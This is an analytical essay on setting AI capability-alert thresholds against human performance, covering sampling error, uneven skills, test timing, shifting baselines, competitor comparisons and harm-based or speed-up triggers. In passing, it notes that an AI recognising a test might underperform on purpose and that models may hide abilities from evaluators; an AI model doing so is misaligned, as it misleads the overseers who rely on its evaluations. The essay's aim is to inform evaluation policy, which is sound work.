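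When a model's true performance is close to a threshold, whether it tests above or below is largely luck. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper on factory quality control, shows that a process exactly at the required level will pass a sample test about half the time. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models improve people's biological protocols, Claude Opus 4 improved scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. The true figure for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2.

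### Where the model fails

The formula treats skill as a single quantity, but AI is better at some tasks than others. Suppose an AI starts 1 SD above the human median in coding, at the median in planning and 2 SD below it in laboratory work, and gains 2 SD a year in each. It passes the 99th percentile after 8 months in coding, 14 in planning and 26 in laboratory work. A trigger that requires this level in any one of the skills therefore fires 18 months before a trigger that requires it in all three. The AI would take only slightly longer than that to go from the median to the level of the best of 1,000 people in a single skill.

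Progress can also come in jumps, even without a new model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that an AI has an ability but not that it lacks one. An AI that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose. In either case the trigger fires late, even if the evaluators measured human performance well.

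The formula also assumes that evaluators test the AI continuously. If the AI improves at the fast pace and they test it every six months, it gains one SD between tests. It would pass the 99th percentile after 14 months, but they wouldn't find out until the test at 18 months.

### The case for a low percentile

Safeguards take time to build, which is the main reason to set a trigger low. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, recommends if-then commitments for dangers that are hard to guard against. One example is preventing a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If AI becomes dangerous at *h* SD above the median and the safeguards take *L* years, the highest trigger that leaves enough time is:

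latest safe trigger = *h* − *r* × *L*

Suppose the danger begins at the 99th percentile and the safeguards take a year to put in place. At the slow pace, the trigger can fire as late as the 98th percentile, but at the fast pace it has to fire by the 63rd. If the safeguards take 18 months at the fast pace, it has to fire by the 25th percentile, when AI is still worse than most people. No percentile is right for every speed of progress, so a trigger that worked well when AI was improving slowly may give far too little warning later.

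Anthropic already uses a fairly low percentile as an early sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants in a test of biological sequence design in April 2026. Anthropic regards this level as necessary but not sufficient for helping experts create new weapons. In the timing model's fast case, AI reaches the 75th percentile ten months before the 99th.

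An early trigger produces false alarms, because many systems that set it off will never be dangerous. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 that would have paused AI development once an AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have now done this or come close, so companies should pause. People who think those models were safe enough to release could conclude instead that the line would have been too low, and the crossing alone doesn't show who is right.

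False alarms do less damage if the early trigger leads to more testing instead of a halt. Karnofsky suggests pairing cheap tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could run in practice. For example, evaluators could test whether an AI can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. An AI that fails the cheap tests would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, so evaluators need to run the expensive test only after the AI passes the cheap ones.

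### The case for experts

An expert standard suits harms that only experts can cause today. Karnofsky argues that few people know how to make a biological weapon, and that even fewer both know how and want to. An AI that could advise people as well as an expert would remove this protection, because anyone with access to it could get the help they need. An AI that only matched the median adult would not remove it, because the median adult has no useful advice to give on making such a weapon.

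The right expert percentile for a trigger depends on how many experts could cause the harm. If an ordinary specialist could guide an amateur to a working weapon, AI becomes dangerous at about the median specialist's level, and a trigger at the 99th percentile would fire too late. A trigger at the median would fire early if only a handful of leading specialists could give that guidance.

Beating experts on a test may be only weak evidence of harm. By April 2026 the best models scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for experts, but Anterola and colleagues judge that the models' measured help with the whole process of making a weapon was still low. They describe the process as a chain of stages whose probabilities of success multiply. If AI raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, but a later laboratory stage succeeds only 1% of the time,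 the whole chain's chance of success is still at most 1%. They warn that laboratory automation is weakening these practical barriers, so a trigger needs tests of the later stages as well as of knowledge.

### The case for the best human

Once AI is better than everyone at a task, people may no longer be able to check its work. Barnett and Thiergart describe one way this could happen. If evaluators suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on examples of expert work to bring the ability out, but no such examples exist for a skill that no human has.

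However, the best human's level is a poor guide to when people lose this control. The person who checks an AI's code is usually an ordinary engineer with limited time, who may stop catching its mistakes long before the AI matches the best programmer. With formal proofs, people may lose control much later or not at all, because a computer can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found.

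Tests are also likely to be weakest at this level. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case in which evaluators lack the resources to design harder tests, so the detection rate falls to 0.1 above a certain level of ability. If each test had an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing that AI had passed the best human, evaluators would need ten tests on average. At one test every three months, that would take more than two years, and AI would gain over 4 SD in that time at the fast pace.

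### Many copies of a median worker

A company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow, so AI can have large effects before any single copy beats the best person. Ten thousand copies working around the clock at human speed put in as many hours as 42,000 people with 40-hour weeks. Karnofsky estimates that the leading AI research teams have at most a few hundred people each, and that AI able to replace them could amount to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. Barnett and Thiergart write that even AI below human level could enable unprecedented attacks by automating them.

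Many copies of an AI can also sometimes replace exceptional skill. If a median-level AI's attempts varied as much as people do, the best of 1,000 attempts would on average equal the best of 1,000 people. The attempts probably vary less, because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. If they varied a third as much, the best of 1,000 would on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the human median, or at the 86th percentile. Running many copies only helps when someone can tell which attempt is best, and extra copies add little when the work depends on a scarce resource such as laboratory time.

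A trigger based on the skill of one copy doesn't account for any of this, so Karnofsky's trigger for AI research includes cost. It fires when AI can do everything a top company's main research teams do, for about the same total cost as the people on those teams.

### How a trigger can move while the AI stays the same

Testing a new group of people can change the human baseline. If evaluators replace the best of ten people with the best of 1,000, the expected baseline rises by 1.7 SD. This postpones the trigger by about 10 months at the fast pace and by 8.5 years at the slow one. Evaluators could do this in good faith, because a larger study looks like an improvement.

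The line also moves if the people tested use AI. If AI help raises human scores by *q* SD a year, the time to the trigger becomes *b*/(*r* − *q*). Suppose AI gains 2 SD a year. A trigger at the 90th percentile then fires after 1.28 years instead of 0.64 if people with AI gain 1 SD a year, and never fires if they also gain 2.

Keeping AI out of the human sample is getting harder. In an experiment by METR (2026), 57 experienced programmers submitted their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Other programmers declined to take part at all. The remaining results therefore come disproportionately from the people and tasks that AI helps least. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among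 programmers from an earlier study and 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems that can spoil a no-AI group. People in the group may quietly start using the tool, receive AI-written templates from colleagues, become discouraged, or work unusually hard to prove they can keep up. Discouragement lowers the human baseline, while the other three raise it.

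Developers can also change what they compare a model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four options: people, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred to competitors' models. The companies argue that adding safeguards to a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available without them. Williams and colleagues reply that companies can't easily judge a competitor's model, and that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users.

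The larger problem is that small increases compound. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten new models can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without breaking the rule. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI, instead of with people or a world without AI, can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. A human baseline prevents this drift if the human standard itself stays fixed.

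### Freezing the human standard

One remedy is to fix the comparison at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether their baseline includes modern AI or only older technology, such as what was available in 2023. Karnofsky sets one of his triggers at what a well-resourced team of top experts could do "as of 2023".

This has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison with 2024, because nobody can give a new test to people from the past. Old human scores remain valid for old tests, but once AI gets full marks on those, evaluators need harder tests and must recruit people who by then work with AI every day. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks it assigns itself. Evaluators could also collect human scores now on tasks far too hard for current AI and keep the tasks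 secret until they need them.

### Confidence bounds

Evaluators could make the trigger account for sampling error. If it fires only when they are 95% confident that AI is above the baseline, the typical delay is 1.64 times the baseline's sampling error, divided by *r*. At the fast pace, that is five weeks for the median of 100 people and six months for the best of ten. Factories use this kind of rule because approving a bad process is the worse mistake for them. With a dangerous AI, it is worse to miss a crossing, so the trigger should fire unless evaluators are 95% confident that AI is *below* the baseline. A small sample then makes the trigger fire earlier, which gives developers a reason to test more people.

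Some companies have taken a similar approach. OpenAI, for example, applied its "High" biological safeguards to GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But a confidence interval for the human baseline accounts only for chance differences in who took the test, so it would not have shown that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 71% of the flaws instead of 5%.

### Several lines instead of one

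With several thresholds, a developer can start with light measures and add more demanding ones later. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, each with responses that the developer fixes in advance. If the thresholds were based on human performance, passing the median specialist might trigger harder tests, passing the 90th percentile stronger security, and passing the 99th a halt.

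If AI improves quickly, it can pass two thresholds between tests. At 2 standard deviations a year, it would go from the 90th to the 99th percentile in about six months. Barnett and Thiergart also note that an early warning sign may appear at the same time as the danger it should precede.

Each line also needs a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that calls for testing models on biology questions but doesn't specify what accuracy would be a concern. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a line that an AI crosses if 10% of its attempts produce code that spreads through a network and causes damage. That line doesn't depend on any human sample, so it can't shift when people change, but it is hard to justify choosing 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

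### Thresholds stated as harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits on the risk itself. A rule could, for example, forbid an AI to raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. How the AI compares with the median or best hacker then matters only insofar as it affects the damage.

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate such damage by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. They estimate that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, far above their reference line of $1 billion. The estimate scales with current worldwide damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are their own guesses. The added damage from public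 access exceeds the line anywhere in that range, but the result for access restricted to vetted users depends on the guesses. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. For biological weapons they could not set a number, because almost no sophisticated attacks are on record. Developers who estimate the harm from their own products also have an incentive to choose low figures.

### Thresholds stated as speed-up

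For AI that does AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that fires when AI progress is at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and the trigger did not fire.

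The earlier trend has to come from a fixed period. If the pace of progress doubles every year and evaluators always compare it with the year before, they will only ever see a doubling, even though after three years progress is eight times as fast as at the start.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this trigger is retrospective. It detects an improvement made before the new model could help with research, so the next improvement may come faster. Extra computing power could also speed up progress without any contribution from AI researchers, but Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress might justify more safeguards whatever its cause.

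They treat five times the pace for three months as equivalent to Anthropic's threshold of twice the pace for a year, since both add one extra year of progress. But the two rules can give very different results. Four times the pace for a whole year would add three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, yet the fivefold trigger would never fire.
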